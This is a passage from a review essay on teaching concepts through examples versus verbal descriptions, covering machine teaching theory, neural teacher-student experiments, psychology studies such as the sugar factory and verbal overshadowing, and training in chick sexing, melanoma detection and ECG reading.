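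We can conclude little from this about any particular network, because networks learn sortings that help with real pears or chess games rather than random ones. Useful sortings may well have enough pattern for a short description. People also seldom need an exact copy of the network's sorting. A description that agrees with the network on 95 pears in 100 could be much shorter than one that agrees on all of them.

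Even if a short description exists, people may be unable to find it. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri point out in *The teaching size* (2019) that finding the shortest program is undecidable, which means that no procedure can do it in every case. If experts try and fail to explain a machine's concept, that is some evidence that the concept is hard to explain, but not proof that no short explanation exists.

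### When examples are shorter than descriptions

Telle and colleagues proposed a measure that treats examples and descriptions more evenly. Their teaching size is the total length of the examples, including everything inside them. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, as the philosophers' emeralds fitted both "green" and "grue", so the learner needs some order of preference. Theirs tries programs from the shortest upwards and accepts the first that fits. The teacher then only has to rule out the programs that come earlier:

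teaching size of c = the length of the shortest set of examples from which the learner infers c

They tested this with a programming language that has seven instructions and turns one string of 0s and 1s into another. One five-instruction program answers an empty input with 0 and any other input with nothing. Two examples are enough to teach it: an empty input gives 0, and the input 0 gives nothing. Together, the examples contain two symbols, not counting the marks that separate inputs from outputs. In the main experiment, the teacher went through 17,252 sets of examples, which identified 5,062 different programs. The examples were usually shorter than the program they taught.

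This is possible because the learner does much of the work by searching, and because teacher and learner agree about which programs to try first. The saving has a limit, which Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo explore in *Conditional Teaching Size* (2021), along with how learners can reuse earlier concepts to learn later ones. The reason for a limit is simple. "Whatever this learner infers from these examples" is itself a description of the concept. So, apart from a few symbols to join the parts together,

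shortest description of c ≤ shortest examples for c + description of the learner

If a page is enough to describe the learner, examples can be at most about a page shorter than a complete description of the concept. A full description of how a person learns would be enormous, so examples for a person could be far shorter than any complete description of the concept. An explanation in words could be too. The single word "overripe" can be enough because the sorter already knows what overripe pears are like. A fair comparison therefore has to be between examples and an explanation for the same person, and the mathematics doesn't determine which will be shorter.

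In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues tested such minimal sets of examples on 30 volunteers and several AI systems, including the language model GPT-3. They chose eight programs of one to eight instructions each from the seven-instruction language. The learners saw one to three examples and predicted the output for five new inputs, then tried again after two more examples and again after another three. The minimal sets were rarely enough. This is unsurprising, because neither the volunteers nor the AI systems ranked concepts by their length in that language. In a larger run with 300 programs, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 18% with the minimal sets to 43% with all the extra examples.

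The volunteers also explained each concept in writing. Concepts with longer programs got fewer correct explanations, and those explanations were longer. So concepts that were complicated in an obscure programming language also tended to be complicated in ordinary language. The best version of GPT-3 made more accurate predictions than the volunteers on average, but the researchers found no prompt that got it to explain the concepts well. Current models are far more capable, so that result is now of historical interest.

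### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

A person who sees examples can also ask why the teacher chose them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations. Let h be a hypothesis about the concept and d the examples. T(d | h) is the probability that a teacher of h would choose d, and L(h | d) is the learner's degree of belief in h after seeing d:

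T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)ᵅ

L(h | d) = T(d | h) P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) P(h′)

The first equation describes a teacher who favours examples that will make the learner believe the right hypothesis, and α measures how strongly. If α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' theorem, where P(h) is how plausible the learner found h beforehand and the sum runs over all the hypotheses she considers. Since each equation depends on the other, one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who chooses at random, then update the learner and the teacher in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

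For example, suppose a tourist is at a market stall that has one pear and one apple. The seller says an unfamiliar word and points at the pear. The tourist thinks the word means either "pear" or "fruit", and initially finds both equally likely. Suppose also that the seller points at random to one of the items the word covers. He would always point at the pear if the word means "pear", but only half the time if it means "fruit". The probability that it means "pear" is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

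But the seller is trying to teach her, so she can learn more from the same pear by considering why he chose it. If the word meant "fruit", pointing at the apple would make her certain of this, while pointing at the pear would leave her only one third sure. With α = 1, a teacher of "fruit" would choose each in proportion to how sure it would make her, so he would point at the apple three times in four and at the pear once. The probability of "pear" is now 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. If she assumes that he expects her to reason this way and chooses accordingly, it rises to 6/7. Repeating the step gives 8/9, and further repetitions bring it closer and closer to 1.

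Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles. Some students saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help someone else guess where it was. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in the corners. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points then tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

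Without such reasoning, Goldman and Kearns prove, teaching a rectangle on a grid takes six examples: two opposite corners and one point just outside each of the four sides. A learner who trusts the teacher to choose corners needs only the two corners. This works only if the teacher deserves that trust, since a teacher could also choose true examples to mislead.

### Teachers who misjudge the learner

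A teacher also needs to know how the learner learns, and small errors can matter. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sees a single point (x, y) and has to infer the slope θ of a line through the origin. It is cautious, so it chooses a shallower slope than the point suggests:

θ = xy/(x² + λ)

The larger λ is, the more cautious the learner. To teach a slope of 1 to a learner with λ = 1, the teacher should show the point (1, 2), because 2/(1 + 1) = 1. This example is false, since the point isn't on the line, but the true point (1, 1) would have taught a slope of only 1/2. If λ is really 2, the learner infers a slope of 2/3 from (1, 2) instead of 1.

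Nobody has an equation this exact for people. In an experiment Zhu reports, researchers used a model of human memory to choose examples that would teach people a cut-off in the middle of a scale. People taught with these examples classified 72.5% of new cases correctly, compared with 69.8% for people taught with random examples. The difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than the theoretical advantage of needing 2 examples instead of 1,000.

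If both teacher and learner are machines, they can adapt to each other, and people may be unable to follow the lessons. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one neural network to choose examples and another to guess the concept from them. When they trained the two together, the student could learn the concepts, but from examples that made no sense to people. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018) explains that such a pair might use pictures of llamas and motorcycles to convey "dog". Theorists had long worried about such private codes. A teacher and a learner with the same numbered list of concepts could agree that showing the 637th object means the 637th concept, and so teach every concept with one example. Goldman and Kearns excluded these codes by requiring the examples to work for any learner that chooses a concept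 consistent with them.

Milli and colleagues remedied this by training the networks in turn. First the student learned from random examples of each concept, so it learned to associate dogs with the concept "dog". Then they froze the student and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. To teach "red", the teacher showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which had only their colour in common. It chose pairs that shared only the relevant properties 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random pairs and 0% for networks trained together. To teach a category of animals, it always chose two animals whose narrowest shared category was the right one, such as an orangutan and a siamang for "ape". Networks trained together did this at most 20% of the time.

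The improved examples also helped people slightly. In a test of concepts such as "red", 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random ones. The networks were small and people already had the concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that this method could teach a concept that only machines have. But it is a reason to be cautious about examples that a machine has chosen because they work well on another machine.

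### When the right concept is not on the learner's list

In a second test, Milli and colleagues showed people lines of different lengths. Each concept had two typical lengths, such as 4 and 16, and people saw two lines before judging whether five others belonged. The teacher network had learned to show one line of each typical length, which is the most informative choice. People taught this way still got only 18% of the concepts entirely right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples. Many seem to have assumed a single typical length somewhere between the two lines, so they wrongly accepted lines of medium length. They probably didn't consider that a concept could have two typical lengths.

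In the equations of Bayesian teaching, if the learner doesn't consider a hypothesis, P(h) is zero, and L(h | d) stays at zero whatever examples she sees. Suppose the market seller's word means "ripe", and the pear and the apple he points at are both ripe. The tourist becomes certain that the word means "fruit", and a ripe plum and a ripe melon would seem to confirm it. If he shook his head over an unripe pear, she would learn that something was wrong, but she couldn't use the equations to work out what, since neither of her hypotheses would fit.

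Learners who allow for mistakes in the labels can go wrong with even more confidence. Suppose the pear sorters think "velm" must mean either "overripe", which agrees with the network on 70 of 100 photographs, or "bruised", which agrees on 60. They also assume that each label has a one in five chance of being wrong. After all 100 photographs, the evidence favors "overripe" over "bruised" by (0.8/0.2)⁷⁰⁻⁶⁰ = 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The sorters are now sure of the nearest concept they had, but they still get 30 pears in 100 wrong. More photographs of the same kind would increase their confidence without reducing their errors.

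This problem is probably common with machine-only concepts, since people don't already use them. A learner might still be able to build the concept from ones she has, as a child who knows "striped" and "horse" can form an idea of a zebra. People also add to their list of hypotheses as they go, while the learners in these models have a fixed list. A careful sorter might notice that 30 labels seem wrong when she expected about 20, and start looking for a new hypothesis.

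A few words from the teacher might help her find it. "Look at the stalk" might lead her to consider concepts that had not occurred to her, and she could then use the photographs to tell which of them was right. The hint could help in this way even though it doesn't define velm and isn't enough on its own to classify a single pear. Similarly, many of the people who failed the test with lines might have passed if they had been told that the lines had two typical lengths, though Milli and colleagues did not try this.

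## Laboratory experiments on telling, showing and practising

A hint like "look at the stalk" helps only if teacher and learner can both see the stalk. In the laboratory, psychologists can control what each of them sees and compare how well the teacher does with words and with demonstrations. They can also train people until they are good at a task, then find out how much of the skill those people can pass on by talking.

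### Teachers who can and can't name what matters

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, paired strangers for an online game. The learner has eight seconds to move a figure and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. The objects are blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. A hidden rule determines which kinds are good. The learner sees the objects but not their values, while the teacher sees both. After each round, the teacher either types messages, which the learner can't answer, or replays the same round while the learner watches. After ten rounds, the learner says which of the eight kinds are good.

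In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished the game. Each pair had a rule with a Boolean complexity of 1, 4 or 6, which is the number of features in the rule's shortest statement. "Blue" has complexity 1, and "solid and pink, or hollow and blue" has complexity 4. A rule of complexity 6 might accept solid pink squares and anything blue except a solid triangle.

Learners did worse as the rules became more complex, and the decline was steeper with demonstrations than with chat. In the fitted model, the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for the simplest rules, about 2.3 times as high at complexity 4 and about 3.6 times as high at complexity 6. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple, though this effect was weak. For example, someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that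 all triangles are good and nothing else is.

Sumers and colleagues suspected that chat did better because teachers could refer to colours and shapes. To test this, they ran a second experiment with another 284 pairs and rules of complexity 1 or 4. Half the teachers saw only where each object was and whether it was good, so they couldn't write "pink" or "triangle". They wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help in the next round because the objects were in different places.

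Without the features, teaching by chat became much less effective and lost its advantage over demonstrations, which worked about as well as before. Even for the simplest rules, pairs who used chat without the features earned fewer points over the whole game than pairs who used demonstrations. But demonstrations did not work well at complexity 4, with or without the features.

Demonstrations were unaffected because a teacher can collect the good objects knowing only which ones they are. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round. The learner then had to work out what the collected objects had in common. At complexity 4, teachers who gave demonstrations rated the game easy, but their learners rated it hard. Teachers who used chat could in principle have passed on more than a demonstration does by listing the value of every object. One did so in every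 round, but most found this too laborious.

A machine teaching a machine-only concept may be in a similar position to the teachers who couldn't see the features. It can label any pear velm or not velm, but if its verdicts don't correspond to any words the sorters know, it can only pick out particular pears. Those teachers' situation is probably the closest that experiments with human teachers have come to a teacher and a learner with no shared abstractions, meaning features that both can perceive and refer to.

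The comparison fails in one important respect, because these teachers lacked features that their learners could see, whereas a machine has features that its learners lack. Learners watching a demonstration only had to work out which of three obvious features counted. The pear sorters would have to discover a property they had never noticed, so demonstrations might fail too. A closer experiment would give the teacher a feature that the learner can see but might easily overlook, such as a slight difference in outline thickness. Some machines, though, share more with their learners than these teachers did. AlphaZero works from the same board that a grandmaster sees, and a language model has learned the words for colours and shapes along with whatever else it uses.

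*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), an earlier study by members of the same group, shows how little words can help when teachers and learners perceive things differently. Objects in this version were worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on both colour and shape. When teachers could see the colours and shapes, their learners averaged 100 points by chat and 98 by demonstration. When teachers saw only the values, their learners averaged 59 by chat and 105 by demonstration. People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so those teachers' messages apparently didn't help. These figures come from 164 pairs and 55 people who played alone.

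The learners who averaged 100 and 98 had learned different things. In half of the games, pink circles were the most valuable objects. Only learners whose teachers could write about colours and shapes valued pink circles as highly as they should. Learners who watched demonstrations understood better that circles in general were good, but not how much the colour mattered. A teacher who collects a pink circle leaves it unclear whether she wanted it because it was pink, because it was a circle, or both. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest starting with demonstrations and then correcting the details in words, but they didn't test this.

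### Passing a concept on in words

The teachers in these games could see the right answers, but *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019) studied teachers who first had to learn the concept themselves. The study recruited 224 people in pairs and excluded 11 pairs. The teacher clicked on 50 drawings of imaginary birds, fish, bugs, flowers or trees to find out which belonged to a species with an invented name, such as "morseth". Teacher and student then chatted freely, and both classified 50 new drawings. The experiment used 50 concepts, built from five kinds of rule.

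Students who had seen no labelled drawings were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. They learned through conversation, which took 57 seconds less than the teachers' own study, though the teachers spent part of that time clicking. Most of the useful messages were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", rather than descriptions of single drawings.

Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. A student's answers differed from their own teacher's on about 11 of the 50 new drawings, and from those of a different teacher of the same concept on 13.5. Students did worse when a teacher missed the obvious word. One teacher, who had to explain that a species of bug had no wings, said it was "like a worm". Features like wings and thorns have everyday names, so the experiment shows that words can pass on new combinations of familiar features very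 well, but not whether they can pass on features that have no name.

People in such experiments already share a vocabulary. To study teaching without one, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, trained pairs of neural networks that started with no common language. One network knew what each colour and shape was worth, and taught the other using either two demonstrations or ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better. As the number of colours and shapes rose to six, the students taught by demonstration did steadily worse, and symbols became the better method.

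The result for three colours may be partly an artefact of the set-up. There are only 3! × 3! = 36 ways to assign the values in that case, compared with 518,400 for six colours and six shapes, and the networks that used symbols did better on the assignments they had trained on than on new ones. Symbols also had a clear advantage on harder tasks when the teacher had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments. Students taught with symbols still did better than chance, while students taught by demonstration did not.

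So words may have an advantage for complicated concepts even without an existing human vocabulary. But each pair of networks played 128,000 games to develop its code, more than any person learning from a machine could play. Nobody checked whether people could understand the symbols, which may be a private code like the ones Milli and colleagues' networks developed.

### Doing a task and showing it

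Most of the demonstrators in the games with coloured shapes played as well as they could. A good teacher might act differently, as when a cook showing a beginner how to prepare chicken washes her hands slowly and in full view, which she would have no need to do if she were just making dinner.

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to move across a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the right goal, and the others had to show a partner which goal it was. Entering the goal would have been enough to show this, but the people showing it still tended to choose routes that pointed away from the other two goals early on. They did so in an average of 1.8 of every 3 trials where such a route was possible, compared with 1.1 for those who only had to reach the goal.

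In a second experiment with another 60 people, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost points. People doing the task took the shortest safe route, while people showing it made detours across every safe colour and walked back and forth between them. Those showing the task returned to a tile they had already visited 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for those doing it. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard algorithm that infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and it identified the safe colours more accurately from the showing routes. They didn't test human learners, so it is unclear how much people would gain from seeing the showing routes.

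AlphaGo's recorded games are examples of doing rather than showing, because AlphaGo chose its moves to win, not to make its ideas easy to see. Puzzles that someone picks for a student are closer to showing. The demonstrators in Sumers and colleagues' games were also mostly doing, so those results may underestimate what a skilled demonstrator could achieve.

People seem to be good at choosing examples for one another. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of beads with a single necklace of ten beads in two colours. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 are the colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second fits 46. Teachers tended to choose simple necklaces like the first. Another 295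 people then tried to recover the patterns from one necklace. They did better with necklaces chosen by a Bayesian model of teaching than with random ones, and best with those chosen by people. The human teachers may have expected learners to read from left to right, which the model didn't allow for. A machine teacher would need to have or gather this kind of information about its learners.

### Categories that people learn but can't describe

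The psychologists F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox have studied information-integration categories, whose rules, unlike those described so far, are hard to put into a sentence that people can use. The usual examples are striped discs that vary in the thickness and tilt of their stripes. In a rule-based category, such as "thick and tilted", a person can judge each property separately. Membership in an information-integration category depends on how the two properties combine, so thicker stripes can tilt further before the disc changes category.

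On paper, an information-integration category can be very simple. If x is how thick the stripes are and y is how much they tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 100, the category might be

A if x > y, otherwise B

But people don't see discs as pairs of numbers, and they have no common unit for thickness and tilt. They can still learn the category through practice with feedback.

Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested whether telling people the answer helps them learn. They divided 58 students into four groups, and each student classified 600 discs with feedback. One group learned a rule-based category after reading that category A meant "thick and tilted". Another learned an information-integration category after reading that category A meant "more thick than tilted". Both groups saw a reminder of their rule after every mistake. The other two groups learned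 the same categories from feedback alone.

With the rule-based category, instructed students got 82% of the last 50 discs right, compared with 65% for the others. At the end, 13 of the 14 instructed students were using a rule of the right type, but only 3 of the 13 others had found one. With the information-integration category, both groups got 80% right. The description "more thick than tilted" was true and concise, but it compares two qualities that have no common scale, and it made no measurable difference.

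This is one of the clearest laboratory cases of a concept that people can learn by practice but that a correct sentence doesn't help them learn. However, only 31 students learned the information-integration category. Rosedahl and colleagues had planned to test 104 people in all, but the pandemic stopped them. The results for this category are compatible with the sentence having no effect, but also with a fairly large benefit or harm (about 0.7 standard deviations either way). The experiment also tested only one sentence, and a teacher might do better by showing a few discs near the boundary and explaining what to compare.

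Ashby and his colleagues attribute the difference to two learning systems in the brain. One tries out rules that people can usually put into words, and the other gradually learns which response goes with which sort of disc. People with aphasia, who have lost some of their language, do poorly at a standard card-sorting test based on rules but not at sorting by overall similarity. However, aphasia often affects other abilities needed for switching rules. Macaques and capuchin monkeys find rule-based categories easier than comparable information-integration ones, while pigeons and rats learn both equally well. Since monkeys have no language, the advantage of rules can't depend on putting them into words.

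Other psychologists doubt that there are two systems. One argument for two systems was that feedback after each answer worked better than seeing labelled examples for information-integration categories, but not for rule-based ones. Edmunds, Milton and Wills, in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, found that feedback could be better for both. If so, a single system that learns some categories less easily than others might explain the results. This dispute matters less to a teacher than the 80% scores, which show what practice can achieve without a useful description.

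### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied a skill that people also found hard to describe, although a short description of it exists. Volunteers managed a simulated sugar factory. In each round they chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and tried to keep production at a target. Apart from a small random variation, the computer used this formula, with workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons:

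new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons. With 700 workers it will next make 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 700 workers, output falls back to 6,000 tons, which is baffling without the formula. A manager who knows the formula can aim for the target every time by setting the number of workers, in hundreds, halfway between the last output and the target, in thousands of tons. To get from 7,000 tons to 9,000, for instance, the factory needs 800 workers.

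Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Some protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Verbal instruction improved people's answers, but it did not improve their control of the factory unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked.

Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, review later experiments that suggest people had learned from practice by remembering which number of workers had succeeded in which situation. When researchers gave them situations from their own earlier rounds, they often knew what to do, but in new situations they did no better than chance. Most of what they had learned was therefore tacit knowledge of particular cases rather than a reusable concept.

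This also helps to explain the poor answers. Good managers stay close to the target and see only a few situations, so they have less to draw on when answering questions than bad managers, who see many. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, concluded that there was little evidence for the strong separation between skill and reportable knowledge that earlier studies had claimed.

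### Testing advice on new learners

People who fail to answer an experimenter's questions about a task might still have useful advice on how to do it. In 1989 William Stanley and colleagues tested this with the sugar factory and a similar task, keeping a simulated person friendly. After every ten trials, they asked learners for complete instructions, then gave transcripts to people who had never tried the task. If these newcomers did better, the instructions must have contained something useful.

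According to Dienes and Berry's review, learners' instructions did eventually help newcomers, but they did not become more useful as soon as the learners themselves suddenly improved. The instructions helped only if the learners gave them about four blocks, or 40 trials, after the improvement. People apparently became good at the task before they could explain it, but with more experience they could explain at least part of it.

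Another team, led by Robert Mathews, used the same method with strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. Learners classified 800 strings with feedback and wrote instructions after every ten. Newcomers who had only the instructions did much better than chance, and they improved as the instructions did, but they never did as well as the people who had written them. In a similar experiment, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry turned people's stated rules directly into answers. These answers were 53% correct, compared with 63% for the people's own answers and 50% for guessing.

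These studies measure what people can say after an hour or so of practice, and people may not have said everything they knew. Someone with a weak hunch about a pair of letters may use it to choose an answer but not think it worth writing down. When researchers asked learners which part of a string made it right or wrong, the parts they chose accounted for nearly all of their success. This suggests that learners could report some of the missing knowledge when asked about particular cases instead of for a general explanation.

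### When words get in the way

Encouraging people to look for a rule can harm their performance. In 1988, Berry and Broadbent had participants talk to a simulated person whose friendliness depended either on what the participant had just said or on what they had said one turn earlier. They told some participants that it might help to work out how the responses were related to their own. This advice improved performance when friendliness depended on the latest remark, but harmed it when friendliness depended on the earlier one. A hint like "look at the stalk" is more useful than "look for a rule" because it directs the learner to the right place.

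Describing something can also interfere with recognising it later. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, then asked half of them to describe the robber and the other half to list American states and their capitals. Those who wrote a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to identify the robber in a line-up. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

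Later studies usually found a smaller effect, so for *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna, Attaya and colleagues organised a replication in 31 laboratories, each aiming to test at least 50 people per condition. Participants watched the original 44-second video, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing eight faces. Describing the robber reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points.

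One of the laboratories then noticed that the organisers had mistakenly put the description before the crossword or similar task, reversing the order of the original experiment. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the study in the original order, the effect was 16 points. Describing a face can therefore make people worse at recognising it, at least when they describe it 20 minutes after seeing it and immediately before the recognition test.

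The people in this study described a single face in their own words, and nobody was teaching them a concept. The result suggests that a trainer should be careful about asking pear sorters to write down what a velm pear looks like just before they go back to the belt. It doesn't show that hearing someone else's description would do the same harm.

### What volunteers and striped discs leave out

Artificial tasks have the advantage that the experimenter invents the rule, so no volunteer can already know it and every answer is definitely right or wrong. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the teaching. Experimenters can also hide colours and shapes from a teacher while leaving everything else unchanged, which would be very hard in ordinary life.

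But the experimenter has also done part of the learner's work. The stripes on a disc vary only in thickness and tilt, so everyone knows what to look at. Pears vary in many ways, and finding the few that matter may be the hardest part. A hint about what to look at could therefore help a lot with pears, though it would be almost useless with the discs. This means the experiments may underestimate how much a few imprecise words can help, especially alongside examples. Sumers and colleagues note that musicians, dancers, cooks and surgeons all have large technical vocabularies and still teach by demonstration, often while talking.

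The learners were also beginners, mostly students or people recruited online, who practised for an hour at most. The experiments can therefore show how well a method works for someone starting from nothing, but not what a professional would learn over months or how much more she could take from an explanation because she already knows the subject. Rosedahl and colleagues propose that trainers use instruction for the parts of a skill that people can put into words, and practice for the rest. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, welcomed the idea but suggested testing it on complex real-world tasks before making drastic changes to training.

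## Training trials in chick sexing, dermatology and ECG reading

Egg producers want to pick out male chicks within hours of hatching, before they pay to feed birds that will never lay. At that age the sexes look almost identical, yet professional chick sexers sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. But a page of instructions can teach beginners much of the visual part, so chick sexing is a poor example of a skill that people can learn only by practice.

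### A minute of reading

For almost two decades, the psychologist Irving Biederman had occasionally studied a published set of photographs of chicks' genitals without seeing how the males differed from the females. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Shiffrar found the difference by watching and interviewing Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. A sexer squeezes the chick's vent open and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. Carlson circled the important area on each photograph, and the psychologists then noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. When they sketched these shapes for Carlson, he agreed that this was the difference.

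They turned this into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Readers first had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above. A male's bead would tend to look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Small drawings showed each shape.

Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 photographs into males and females, and nobody told them which answers were right. Those who then read the sheet improved from 60.5% to 84% on a second attempt, while those who tried again without it fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each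 picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The novices would not have beaten the professionals in a hatchery. They hadn't learned to handle a bird, many of the photographs showed rare types, and a sexer holding a live chick can vary the pressure of her fingers to see the bead better. Biederman and Shiffrar also used the same photographs in which they had found the rule, so this was not quite a transfer test, and the rule may fit those photographs better than it fits other chicks. The two groups of novices came from different universities, the second group had nothing to read in place of the sheet, and neither group was tested later on what they remembered. Still, an extra minute of study could hardly explain a gain of more than 20 points by itself.

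The experiment shows that a skill can have an explanation even when experts fail to give it. Sexers had trained by sorting live birds and having experts check the results, and none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had part of the explanation. Like the short wire that Collins's laser builders failed to mention, the shape of the bead was easy to describe once someone had noticed that it mattered. It helped that Carlson could point to the right place and that anyone can see whether a bump is round. Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people learn such contrasts easily because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas lengths and degrees of curvature are harder to judge. The striped discs in the previous section had no such contrast.

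Practice still matters for unusual birds. Sexers estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy but several years to learn all the rare types. One had heard that there were over 1,000 rare types for each sex. Sexers had a financial reason to learn them. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers a cent for every correct bird and charged them 35 cents for every mistake, so a sexer with 98% accuracy earned 28 cents per 100 birds and one with 99% accuracy earned 64 cents. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could shorten the time needed to learn them, though they did not test this.

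### Rules or photographs for melanoma

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can look like a harmless mole. Health campaigns often teach the public the ABCD rule, which lists four warning signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour and a diameter over six millimetres. In *Superiority of a cognitive education with photographs over ABCD criteria*, Girardi, Gaudy and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 255 people to four groups. One group received a leaflet with the rule, another photographs chosen to help people tell melanomas from harmless moles, a third photographs with explanations, and the fourth nothing. Everyone judged 40 slides beforehand and again a week later.

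The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of melanomas that people caught, and specificity, the share of harmless moles that they correctly passed. In the group that read the rule, sensitivity rose from 80% to 84%, but specificity fell from 65% to 56%. In the group that saw the photographs, sensitivity did not change and specificity rose from 66% to 81%. Adding explanations to the photographs produced a similar but smaller benefit.

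Girardi and colleagues then made people anxious and tested them again, since someone who has found a strange mole is likely to be worried. Specificity dropped to 44% in the group with the rule, while the photographs continued to help. The benefit lasted at least a week, but it is unclear whether the groups spent equal time on their leaflets.

The rule probably did poorly partly because its terms are matters of degree. Many ordinary moles are slightly asymmetrical, and a reader who doesn't know how irregular a harmless border can be may start to suspect all of them. The chick sexers' rule, by contrast, concerned a difference in shape that is usually clear. Photographs of both kinds of mole give people a standard of comparison that the four letters alone don't provide.

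Later work suggests that the choice of photographs matters. *Image Training, Using Random Images of Melanoma* reports that a version of the rule and a random selection of melanoma pictures improved novices' specificity about equally, with no effect on sensitivity. *Viewing Exemplars of Melanomas and Benign Mimics of Melanoma* reports that seeing both kinds of image modestly improved people's diagnoses compared with the rule. Examples of what a concept excludes may therefore be as important as examples of what it includes. A January 2026 scoping review, *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, concludes that novices can learn to detect melanoma from harmless and malignant cases shown side by side, while teaching them the rules has little effect.

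Rules may work better with pictures and a teacher. Spadafora, Pampena and colleagues (2025), in *Passive versus active educational interventions for nevus and melanoma classification*, gave 336 people in Italy an illustrated booklet. It covered the ABCD signs, with E added for "evolution" (change over time), and the "ugly duckling" rule of looking for the mole that differs from a person's others. A dermatologist first explained the contents in person to about half of the participants, and everyone had 15 minutes to read the booklet.

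Before the lesson, people recognized 71% of the suspicious moles. Immediately afterwards, they recognized 86% with the booklet alone and 87% with the explanation, and after 30 days, 84% and 87%. The small advantage of the explanation could be due to the extra teaching time. People returned only 30% of the answers for the last test. The percentages cover only suspicious moles, so they don't show whether people raised more false alarms, as the readers of Girardi and colleagues' rule did. Since everyone saw both rules and pictures, the trial can't separate their effects.

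### Cases that resemble earlier cases

People who know the rules for a diagnosis still use cases they remember. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) found that people diagnosed skin disorders better when a case resembled one they had already seen. The effect was still there after two weeks, and it was about the same whether people gave a quick first impression or argued for several possible diagnoses before choosing. Allen and the same colleagues reported in 1992 that people diagnose previously seen cases more accurately than new ones. Presumably resemblance can also mislead, when a new rash looks like an old one with a different cause. These experiments measured the influence of earlier cases and did not compare ways of teaching, so they had no alternative lesson of equal length.

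*The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning* (Ark, 2005), a master's thesis, describes two later dermatology studies that separated the effect of a slide looking like earlier cases from the effect of it having more of the disease's typical features. Both made diagnoses more accurate, for medical students and for qualified doctors in training. So examples and descriptions both helped, and a teacher might do well to encourage students to use both.

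Ark tested this idea with electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Textbooks give precise criteria for reading them, such as an extra peak in one part of the trace, but reading them well is difficult. *EYE-ECG*, a training study, cites a 2020 analysis in which medical students averaged 42% and heart specialists 75%. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) found mixed results from checklists and from showing beginners where experts look, although showing beginners where to look had worked for the chick's bead.

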